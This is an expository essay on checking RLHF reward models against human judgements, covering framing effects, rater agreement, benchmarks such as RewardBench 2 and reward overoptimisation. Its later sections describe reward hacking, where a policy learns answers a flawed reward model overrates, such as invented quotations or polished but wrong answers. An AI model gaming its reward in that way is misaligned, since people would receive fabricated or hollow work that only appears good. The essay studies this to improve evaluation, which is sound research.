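# Validating learned reward models against human judgements, and the problem of framing effects

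## Reward models, human ratings and framing effects

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually a language model's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between such outputs, so that it gives higher scores to answers people are more likely to prefer. They then use the scores to train the language model, or to pick the best of several answers it has produced. When they use the scores for training, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

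Learning a reward model from human judgements is appealing because most people can tell which of two answers they like better, even though nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or considerate answer. To check a reward model, developers usually compare its scores with human ratings that they kept out of the training data. Agreement between the two doesn't by itself show that the model has learned what people value, because ratings depend partly on how the question is asked. People can answer differently when the wording, order or layout of a question changes, and a model fitted to their answers may learn these effects along with their preferences. The same worry applies to any preference-learned value model, meaning any model fitted to people's choices or ratings to predict what they value, such as a model of moral judgement.

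### From a click to a training signal

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which a prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. Answer B attributes it to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater, the person who compares or scores the outputs, reads both and chooses A.

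The dataset leaves out some of what the rater thought, and often some of what the rater recorded. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; others use eight points and no tie, so the rater must favour one answer. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce these grades to binary labels for training, marking the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the answer beat the alternative on the screen, and both might be wrong.

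Studies differ in how they collect and process comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time and used every pair from each ranking, so nine answers yielded 36 pairs. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so a typical label in that dataset is one person's view on one occasion.

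The reward model is usually built from a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The model usually receives only the prompt and one answer, not the rival answer, the instructions to the raters or the layout of their screen.

Connecting scores with clicks takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everybody uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

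P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0 because the formula uses only the difference, so a score means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

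Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. When the model scores A two points above B, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose A and about 2.13 if the rater chose B. Because confident mistakes incur large penalties, yes-or-no labels produce graded scores. If raters pick the more precise answer in 73% of a large number of similar pairs, the scores of the more and less precise answers settle about one point apart, since a wider gap would add more penalty on the other 27% than it would remove on the 73%.

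All this assumes that each answer has a place on a single scale. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such scale, but the fitting procedure still returns three numbers. The classical justification for representing preferences by one number is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which holds for preferences that satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences drift over time and depend on context and framing.

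The scores finally act on a policy, the language model that the reward model helps to train or whose outputs it helps to select. The simplest use is best-of-N: the policy generates N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. In rejection sampling, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe it, developers use the scores to pick out good answers and then train on those. In reinforcement learning proper, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues maximised, in essence,

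r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. They included it because a policy that trains too hard against an imperfect score ends up exploiting the imperfections.

In the sky example, the policy should become more likely to mention scattering and less likely to write "and stuff". But answer A is also slightly longer than B and contains a technical term, and we can't tell from the click which of these features led the rater to choose it. Telling them apart requires a large and varied set of pairs, and raters whose choices don't depend on the wrong feature.

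### Prediction, stability and truth

Agreement between a reward model and human ratings can bear on three separate questions: whether the model predicts the ratings, whether the ratings are stable, and whether the ratings track what is good or right.

How well a reward model predicts human choices is easier to measure than whether those choices are stable or deserve to be followed. The usual statistic is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that the rater chose. Random guessing would score 50%. Stability is measured by inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item, and by test-retest consistency, which is how often one rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. Neither measure shows whether the ratings deserve to be followed. Some domains have an independent check.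 For example, a mathematical answer can be proved right or wrong, and a few lines of code can verify that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Human preferences are most in demand where no such check exists, as with the tone of a condolence letter or a moral dilemma.

A reward model's agreement with human ratings can overstate or understate how well it judges answers. If raters always picked the longer answer, their ratings would be perfectly stable and a reward model could predict them almost without error, but the ratings would be useless as a guide to accuracy. If raters instead made careless, independent slips and picked the better answer only 70% of the time, a reward model that always scored the better answer higher would agree with them on about 70% of pairs, so it would look mediocre even though it judged every pair correctly.

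Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, the degree to which it measures what its users want to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable but not valid. A model trained to predict that scale's readings from people's height and build would learn to predict weight plus three kilos, and comparing its predictions with fresh readings from the same scale would not reveal the error.

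Bradley-Terry scores concern only rankings and gaps, so a rater who is equally generous to every answer does no harm, just as a scale that adds three kilos to everybody still ranks two people correctly. The damaging errors affect one side of a comparison more than the other, as they would if the scale added three kilos only for people wearing a certain kind of shoe.

(Philosophers use "reliability" differently. In their debate about moral intuitions, a reliable judgement is one that tends to be true, which is closer to what a psychologist would call validity.)

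### Framing effects and order effects

A doctor can report the same fact by telling a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die from it. If patients are more willing to choose surgery after hearing the first statement than the second, the difference is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by presenting the same relevant facts differently. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) described the outcomes of surgery and radiation therapy to some respondents as chances of living and to others as chances of dying.

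The word "relevant" matters in that definition because not every change in how raters are given their task is a change of frame. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the same rater preferred different answers under the two instructions, that would not be a framing effect, because the instructions set different priorities. But if raters must choose between two answers, with no ties, asking which they would keep presents the same choice as asking which they would throw away. A rater who keeps A under the first wording and throws A away under the second has shown a framing effect. Some cases fall between these two and are harder to classify, and anyone who calls something a framing effect has already decided that the difference in presentation should not have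 mattered.

An order effect is a change in judgement caused by the sequence or position in which items appear. The usual test shows two items to one group in the order AB and to another in the order BA, then compares their responses. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes such a design for moral dilemmas. In a rating task, the order might be an answer's position on the left or right of the screen, its place in a list of nine answers, or which pair the rater judged just before. Many writers count order effects as framing effects because order is part of the presentation.

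A frame may distort an opinion the rater already held. It may also supply the answer when the rater had no prior opinion, because some people form a preference only while answering (a constructed preference) and others answer without having any opinion (a non-attitude).

Rating tasks leave plenty of room for framing effects. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they trained on reflected the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the people who gave the instructions, and they called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data. Lambert notes that the effect of subtle interface changes is still not well studied. Outsiders can do little to study it because, by his account, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

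### Why more raters do not remove a framing effect

The obvious remedy for unsteady ratings is to collect more of them. For one kind of error it works well. Write a rater's score for an answer as

rating = v + f + e

where v is the value that the rating ought to reflect, f is a shift that the framing causes in everybody, and e is the individual rater's slip, as likely to be too high as too low. Averaged over n independent raters, the slips mostly cancel, and what remains of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 raters it is a tenth of its size for one. The shift f is the same in every rating, so the average contains all of it, however large n becomes.

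Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a bold answer to a cautious one when asked which to keep, but that only 45% do when asked which to throw away, because the second wording makes them look harder for faults and the bold answer has a visible one. Increasing the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 under the second wording would reduce the standard error from about five percentage points to about half a point, but it wouldn't show whether 45% or 60% is the better guide. A Bradley-Terry reward model would score the bold answer 0.41 higher than the cautious one under the first wording and 0.20 lower under the second, so the wording alone reverses the ranking.

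Validation then reinforces the effect of the wording. Developers who collected all their labels under the "throw away" wording would test the reward model on labels from the same source. A model that scored the cautious answer higher would agree with 55% of those labels, and one that scored the bold answer higher would agree with 45%, so the developers would keep the first model. If they had used the other wording throughout, they would have kept the second with equal confidence.

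Existing methods allow for random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. Under that assumption, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored option is 84% rather than 88% for a score difference of 2, and it never exceeds 95%. Their formula has no term for a mistake that all raters make together. Yet the work exposes raters to shared influences. In the InstructGPT project, the raters followed the same written instructions and asked the researchers questions in the same chat room. This helps raters agree but does not make their errors independent.

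Some shared errors can easily be turned into something close to random noise. Software can do this to a preference for the left by putting each answer there half the time. A reward model that scores one answer at a time could not learn that preference anyway, because an answer's text doesn't show where it appeared on the screen. Errors that favour a feature of the text, such as length, confidence or caution, would remain. Alternating between the "keep" and "throw away" wordings would expose the gap between them, but there is no particular reason to treat the resulting average, about 52%, as what people really prefer.

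Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to raters had led InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied at length that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they thought that raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedge and that the reward model picked this up. Such an instruction changes the question as well as its framing, but a framing error that favoured hedging would affect the policy in the same way. Raters would share a bias towards hedging, their labels would reflect it, and the policy would learn to hedge more.

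### The same difficulty in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have long tested principles in a similar way. For example, the principle that one should always do what saves the most lives implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor if his organs would save five patients. Most people recoil at this. Their reaction is a case intuition, an immediate judgement about a particular case that they have not inferred from a stated principle. Philosophers treat it as evidence against the principle, much as a developer treats a mismatch with human ratings as evidence against a reward model. But if such judgements change when the case is described as saving five people instead of killing one, or when a different case comes first, then a principle may fit them because of how the cases were presented. Philosophers can give up an intuition as well as a principle, and in the method of reflective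 equilibrium they adjust each to the other until the two cohere. However, they have no independent, accurate measure against which to check the result.

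## Agreement with human judgements and benchmark labels

A reward model that judges every pair correctly can still have a pairwise accuracy of only 70% on held-out labels if the raters are careless. The ceiling, which is the best accuracy any model could reach, depends on how the raters disagree as well as how often.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose that on every pair each rater takes the majority view with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both take the majority view or both depart from it:

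P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible model always gives the higher score to the majority's choice, so it matches a single rater's label with probability q. If two raters agree on 63% of pairs, q is about 75.5%, since 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. This ceiling on accuracy is well above the 63% agreement between raters because only one person's errors lower the model's accuracy, while two people's errors lower their agreement with each other.

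That calculation assumes all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 26% of pairs are so clear that everybody agrees and the other 74% are coin flips. Two raters then agree on 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 63% of pairs, as before. But no model can do better than chance on the coin flips, so the ceiling is now 63% too.

These two cases turn out to be the extremes. Let p be the probability that a rater takes the majority view on a particular pair, and let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. Averaged over all pairs,

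agreement = (1 + mean of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + mean of d) / 2

Because d lies between 0 and 1, its mean is at least the mean of d² and at most the square root of that mean. If the agreement rate is a, the ceiling, which is the highest score any model can reach, is therefore between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. With 63% agreement, a reward model that scores 63% might be at the ceiling or more than twelve points below it.

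Developers can narrow this range by collecting several labels for each pair. Four raters should split two against two on about 21% of pairs if all pairs are equally hard, and on about 28% in the coin-flip case. Testing against the majority vote of three raters, instead of one rater's label, would raise the ceiling to about 85% if all pairs were equally hard. It would not raise the ceiling in the coin-flip case, because the majority of three random labels is also random.

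The ceiling limits only how well a model can predict the raters, who may all make the same mistakes. Suppose raters who judge answers on their merits pick the better one 75% of the time, so that two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs. New instructions then lead them all to pick the longer answer 95% of the time, though length is unrelated to quality. Agreement rises to 90.5% and the ceiling to 95%, while the share of labels that mark the better answer falls to 50%. Anyone who used agreement to measure data quality would wrongly conclude that the labels had improved.

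### How often raters agree

In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. An agreement rate of 72.6% puts the ceiling on accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%, so the 72.4% result could be almost at the limit or as much as about eleven points below it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, reports average agreement of about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers.

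Neither figure shows why people disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated the reasons in *Diverging Preferences*, using individual ratings from two more recent datasets whose creators had previously released only aggregated ratings. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each answer on a scale of 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference.

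Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where every rater either called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 omits the pairs with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues put them back. Dropping such pairs raises both the agreement rate and the ceiling by removing the questions that divide people.

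They also reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Using a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, they found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, assuming a choice between two equally popular options. MultiPref's raters may have agreed about as loosely, but the comparison is rough because their ratings were on a graded scale.

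To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories, allowing a pair to have more than one cause. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of cases, respectively, and an ambiguous prompt to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or forgiven, contributed to 14% and 24%.

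Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not carelessness. If so, dissenting votes are usually not the slips that the first calculation of the ceiling assumed, and asking more people won't make the disagreement go away. But Zhang and colleagues identified the causes by reading the pairs themselves, and they agreed only moderately with each other (kappas just under 0.6). We also can't tell from a single rating per person whether a taste for short answers is settled or passing. Finally, a change in the instructions could make length and formatting more or less important to every rater at once, and disagreement would then fall even though the answers and the raters were the same.

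They then trained reward models on each dataset and compared their predictions with every rater's label on 500 held-out pairs. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes predicted 66.3% of the labels in MultiPref and 68.3% in HelpSteer2. Two published reward models several times its size did slightly worse on MultiPref, at 65.1% and 63.8%. The scores may be similar because the models are near the highest accuracy possible, or because they share a weakness.

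Models with almost identical accuracy differed in how well they recognised divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues built a model that predicts both an average score and a spread of scores for each answer. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, 0.1 points above the ordinary model's. They also tested how well each model's scores separated strongly diverging pairs from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model with the spread scored 0.62 and the ordinary one 0.46. Training a Bradley-Terry model on every individual vote gave 0.44, although in theory this should bring the two answers' scores close together where the votes are split. A large gap between two scores therefore did not show that people had agreed about the answers.

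### Preference labels and correctness labels

A benchmark can use answers that its designers have checked instead of asking people which answer they prefer. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, does both. According to Malik and colleagues, the human-preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from competing models. The correctness part uses right and wrong answers to five existing tests, in subjects including mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, like HelpSteer2, relies on human raters.

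The ceiling derived above limits a reward model's accuracy on preference labels, and developers seldom know exactly how high it is. With correctness labels, the ceiling depends only on mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 97%, however much people would have disagreed about which answer they liked. Biases that raters share cannot affect correctness labels, because raters do not vote on them, but biases of the people who write the key can.

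Malik and colleagues chose correctness labels for RewardBench 2, partly because they considered preferences too subjective to prescribe as a target. They started from about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70% of these are previously unreleased questions that users had asked a chatbot and agreed to share. New prompts matter because developers can train on old ones, even by accident. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from a reward model's training data because they overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

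In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest, so random guessing yields 25%. A model that won 90% of its individual comparisons, each independently of the others, would beat all three wrong answers only 73% of the time. One maths item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. In the right answer it is acute and scalene, and in the wrong answers it is obtuse. In the Focus domain, the wrong answers miss the point of the question. For example, a user asks about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one of the wrong answers discusses the bombings' effects on the environment.

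The Ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. Its result on the test also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. If "red" scores 5, "green" scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 3.5, the model has ranked everything correctly, but the gap between red and green is 1, while the gap between green and the wrong answer is only 0.5. Raters who had to choose between red and green, with no option to tie, could easily have taught the model this preference. The test can therefore detect an arbitrary preference without identifying its source.

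The best model in Malik and colleagues' table is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 84.1. Two teams reported slightly higher scores for their own systems. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, reached 85.1 without training a reward model on human preferences. They had one language model write a list of criteria for each prompt and another mark the answer against them. They also added an overall mark and used code to check requirements such as a word limit. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, reached 85.0 with a language model that looks up rubrics and runs checks as needed, and 86.0 when they also gave it material specific to each item.

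These leads are too small to settle which system is best. The average gives all six domains equal weight, and two of them have only 102 and 160 prompts, so by a rough calculation sampling error alone is about one point. The systems differ much more from one domain to the next:

| Domain | Prompts | Check on the labels | Skywork V2 (Malik and colleagues) | Criteria, overall mark and code (Weng and colleagues) |
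|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Computer code, then a manual check | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 495 | Manual check of the method, not of each item | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 | 97.3 |
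| Average | | | 84.1 | 85.1 |

A developer who cares about relevance and one who cares about arithmetic would choose differently from this table, even though the averages are a point apart. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a larger trade-off, with its system beating Skywork's model by 81.9 to 64.1 on precise instruction following but losing to it by 72.4 to 96.7 on safety. A high average doesn't guarantee a good policy either, since Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling much better than those of reinforcement learning.

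When the judge is a general-purpose language model, its score also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested one model on the same items in three ways. It scored 81.1 with a plain prompt, 77.7 when they pasted their evaluation resources into the prompt, and 85.0 when they let it look the resources up selectively.

### Separating quality from polish

Correctness labels are especially useful when the designers also control what else differs between the answers. RM-Bench, which *RightDiff* (2026) describes as a test that rewards substance over style, contains answers with planted errors and varies how polished the answers look. The correct answer is more polished than the wrong one on easy items and less polished on hard items. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters at 88.9% on the easy items and 42.1% on the hard ones, where chance is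 50%. On the hard items, then, the model chose the more polished wrong answer more often than the correct one. Skywork's later model, shown in the table above, scores 97.0% on the easy items and 86.5% on the hard ones.

The older model scores a respectable 75.3 on RewardBench 2, whose items don't deliberately set style against substance. Correct labels were therefore not enough to expose the model's bias towards polished answers. Someone had to suspect the bias and build pairs in which the more polished answer was the wrong one. With preference labels, the bias might even have raised the model's score, since raters can like polish too.

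*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to reward models for generated video. It paired each clip with a copy changed in one way that should make it worse, such as shuffled segments or stuttering motion, and labelled the original as better. Human raters agreed with the label on 347 of 360 pairs, about 96%, and called a tie on all 64 control pairs, in which both clips were identical. The best of nine reward models averaged 73.3% across the benchmark's 8,000 pairs, but scored 60.8% on the shuffled clips, where the human raters were right every time.

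Ordinary preference benchmarks would not have revealed this. On one of them, GenAI-Bench, Li and colleagues could predict 74.1% of the human labels just from knowing which two systems had generated the clips. A reward model could therefore reach 74% there by detecting which clip came from the stronger generator, without assessing whether events happened in a sensible order.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of labels matters less than this implies. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the correctness part of PPE and 0.89 with scores on its human-preference part. But these correlations show only that the models keep roughly the same order, and they would be just as high if all 17 had learned the same mistake. The models also had a lot in common, since one team trained them all, mainly on two collections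 of preference data. Li and colleagues tested nine video models with more varied origins and found no significant correlation between the models' rankings on published benchmarks and their accuracy on shuffled clips.

### Questions without an answer key

Correctness labels limit a benchmark to questions with checkable answers. Malik and colleagues were cautious in the safety domain because users may disagree about what a model should do. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks using a language model as the judge keep only items on which people largely agree. They had found that such a judge picked a winner on 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, about as often as on the pairs where raters agreed (73%). Leaving out disputed items prevents the judge from penalising a model for taking the less popular side, but it also removes many of the questions on which people's values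 differ.

Even items with an answer key involve value judgements. One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The answer marked correct is a refusal that mentions infection and scarring, and the three marked wrong give instructions. A manual check of the labels can easily confirm which answer is the refusal, but it cannot settle whether refusing does more good than explaining how to do it with sterile needles. Skywork's score of 96.7 in this domain therefore measures agreement with the policy behind the labels. Other benchmark designers may build in the opposite policy without intending to. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied.

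These benchmarks also omit what suits a particular person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to test this with pairs in which both answers are good but only one meets a particular user's wishes. Each question came with a list of things the user wanted covered, and a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. For meeting the user's wishes, human raters gave the answers that followed the list about 4.9 out of 5 on average, and the others about 1.5. No reward model they tested got more than 75.94% of the pairs right in any of the three subject areas, and the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 got between 67% and 72%.

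In the main test, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no information about the user, so these scores do not simply reflect a failure to account for what users want. The models still beat chance, which suggests that the two answers also differed in ways that most people care about. The human ratings support this, since the answers that ignored the user's wishes also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness.

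The user's list of wishes serves as the reference answer for that user, as a checked solution does for a maths problem. Unlike the maths solution, though, the list might have been different if the question had been worded differently.

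## Whether agreement predicts the behaviour of the trained model

A benchmark tests a reward model on existing answers. Training is a harder test because the reward model's scores influence which answers the policy gives next. Developers therefore want a benchmark score to have predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts the quality of the policy trained with the reward model. A reward model can rank a fixed set of pairs almost perfectly and still train a bad policy if the policy can learn to give the few answers that the reward model overrates.

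### How optimisation finds errors

Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that it scores any answer with an invented quotation above all those without one. If 1% of the policy's answers contain an invented quotation, only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so pairwise accuracy is at least 98%. But best-of-N sampling picks an answer with an invented quotation whenever at least one of the N answers has one. That happens 15% of the time with 16 answers, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it makes high-scoring answers more common and so can raise the share with invented quotations above 1%.

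Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of failure. Overoptimisation means pursuing an imperfect score so hard that the real objective suffers. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model from the InstructGPT project stood in for them. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. As they optimised harder against a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

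gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting policy would usually give, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They proposed the formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000.

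Careless raters can't explain the fall, because the gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the winner. Simple random error in the smaller models can't explain it either. Gao and colleagues show that if a score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the score yields a smaller gain than the score indicates, but never a loss. The fall must come from another kind of error, such as the reward model consistently overrating a certain type of answer.

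They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal losses on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well. This gives some support to ordinary validation, at least for similar models trained on labels from the same source. Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a policy directly on preference pairs.

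### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's performance in both uses. For best-of-N, they had a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results of the answers they selected.

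Best-of-16 closely resembles the benchmark, since in both a reward model picks from a fixed set of answers. The 113 reward models also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. The result depends on the generator too. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak one because stronger generators got so many answers right that choosing among those answers revealed little about the reward models.

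For reinforcement learning, they trained the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, using 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
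| Same lineage, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a worse policy. The worst reward model, which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed labels, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But among the nine reward models that matched the policy, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference above about 50. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine.

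The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores also did best in best-of-16, yet they barely improved the policy. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both models descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Two other reward models shared the policy's lineage but were trained on a different set of prompts, and they also underperformed.

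If the three models trained on reversed labels are excluded, the published scores show a correlation of about −0.7 between benchmark score and policy quality. Most of this correlation comes from the five mismatched models, so it does not show that worse reward models train better policies. But a developer who downloaded the highest-scoring model would have chosen one of the worst for this purpose. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe for a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy.

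Agreement with people would not have been a better guide. On the human-preference part of PPE, the three Llama-based reward models were again among the top scorers. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for these reward models with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained. But they used only one starting policy, and their study doesn't settle why lineage matters so much.

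### Accurate rankings and slow learning

Pairwise accuracy does not measure how far apart two scores are. This gap matters in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's average for that prompt and less likely when it scores below. If all the policy's usual answers receive nearly the same score, the training signal is weak, even when the reward model ranks them correctly.

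Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem to this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Let V be the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the starting policy's own answers, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the minimum time tenfold. Because developers usually rescale scores before training, the problem arises when the scores of the policy's answers are close together relative to the reward model's full range. For example, a reward model may separate gibberish from prose by a wide margin but barely separate two fluent answers, while the policy writes only fluent answers.

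They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. For example, a reward model might score the best of 1,000 possible answers far above the rest but rank the other 999 in exactly the wrong order. It would get only 0.2% of pairs right, yet a policy that maximises its score would give the best answer.

That second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters support the theory. Since the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give, the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models failed with a Tulu policy, but nobody has shown that it does.

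Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some mistakes speed training up. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer (true value 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 60% of the time and a bad one (0) the other 39%. The average value is 0.31. In the simplest case that they analyse, the push on each answer is

push = probability × (score − average score)

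With perfectly accurate scores, the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 and the excellent one only 0.01 × 0.69 ≈ 0.007. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the average drops to 0.01, the push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.006 and the push on the excellent one rises to about 0.010, so the policy moves towards the excellent answer.

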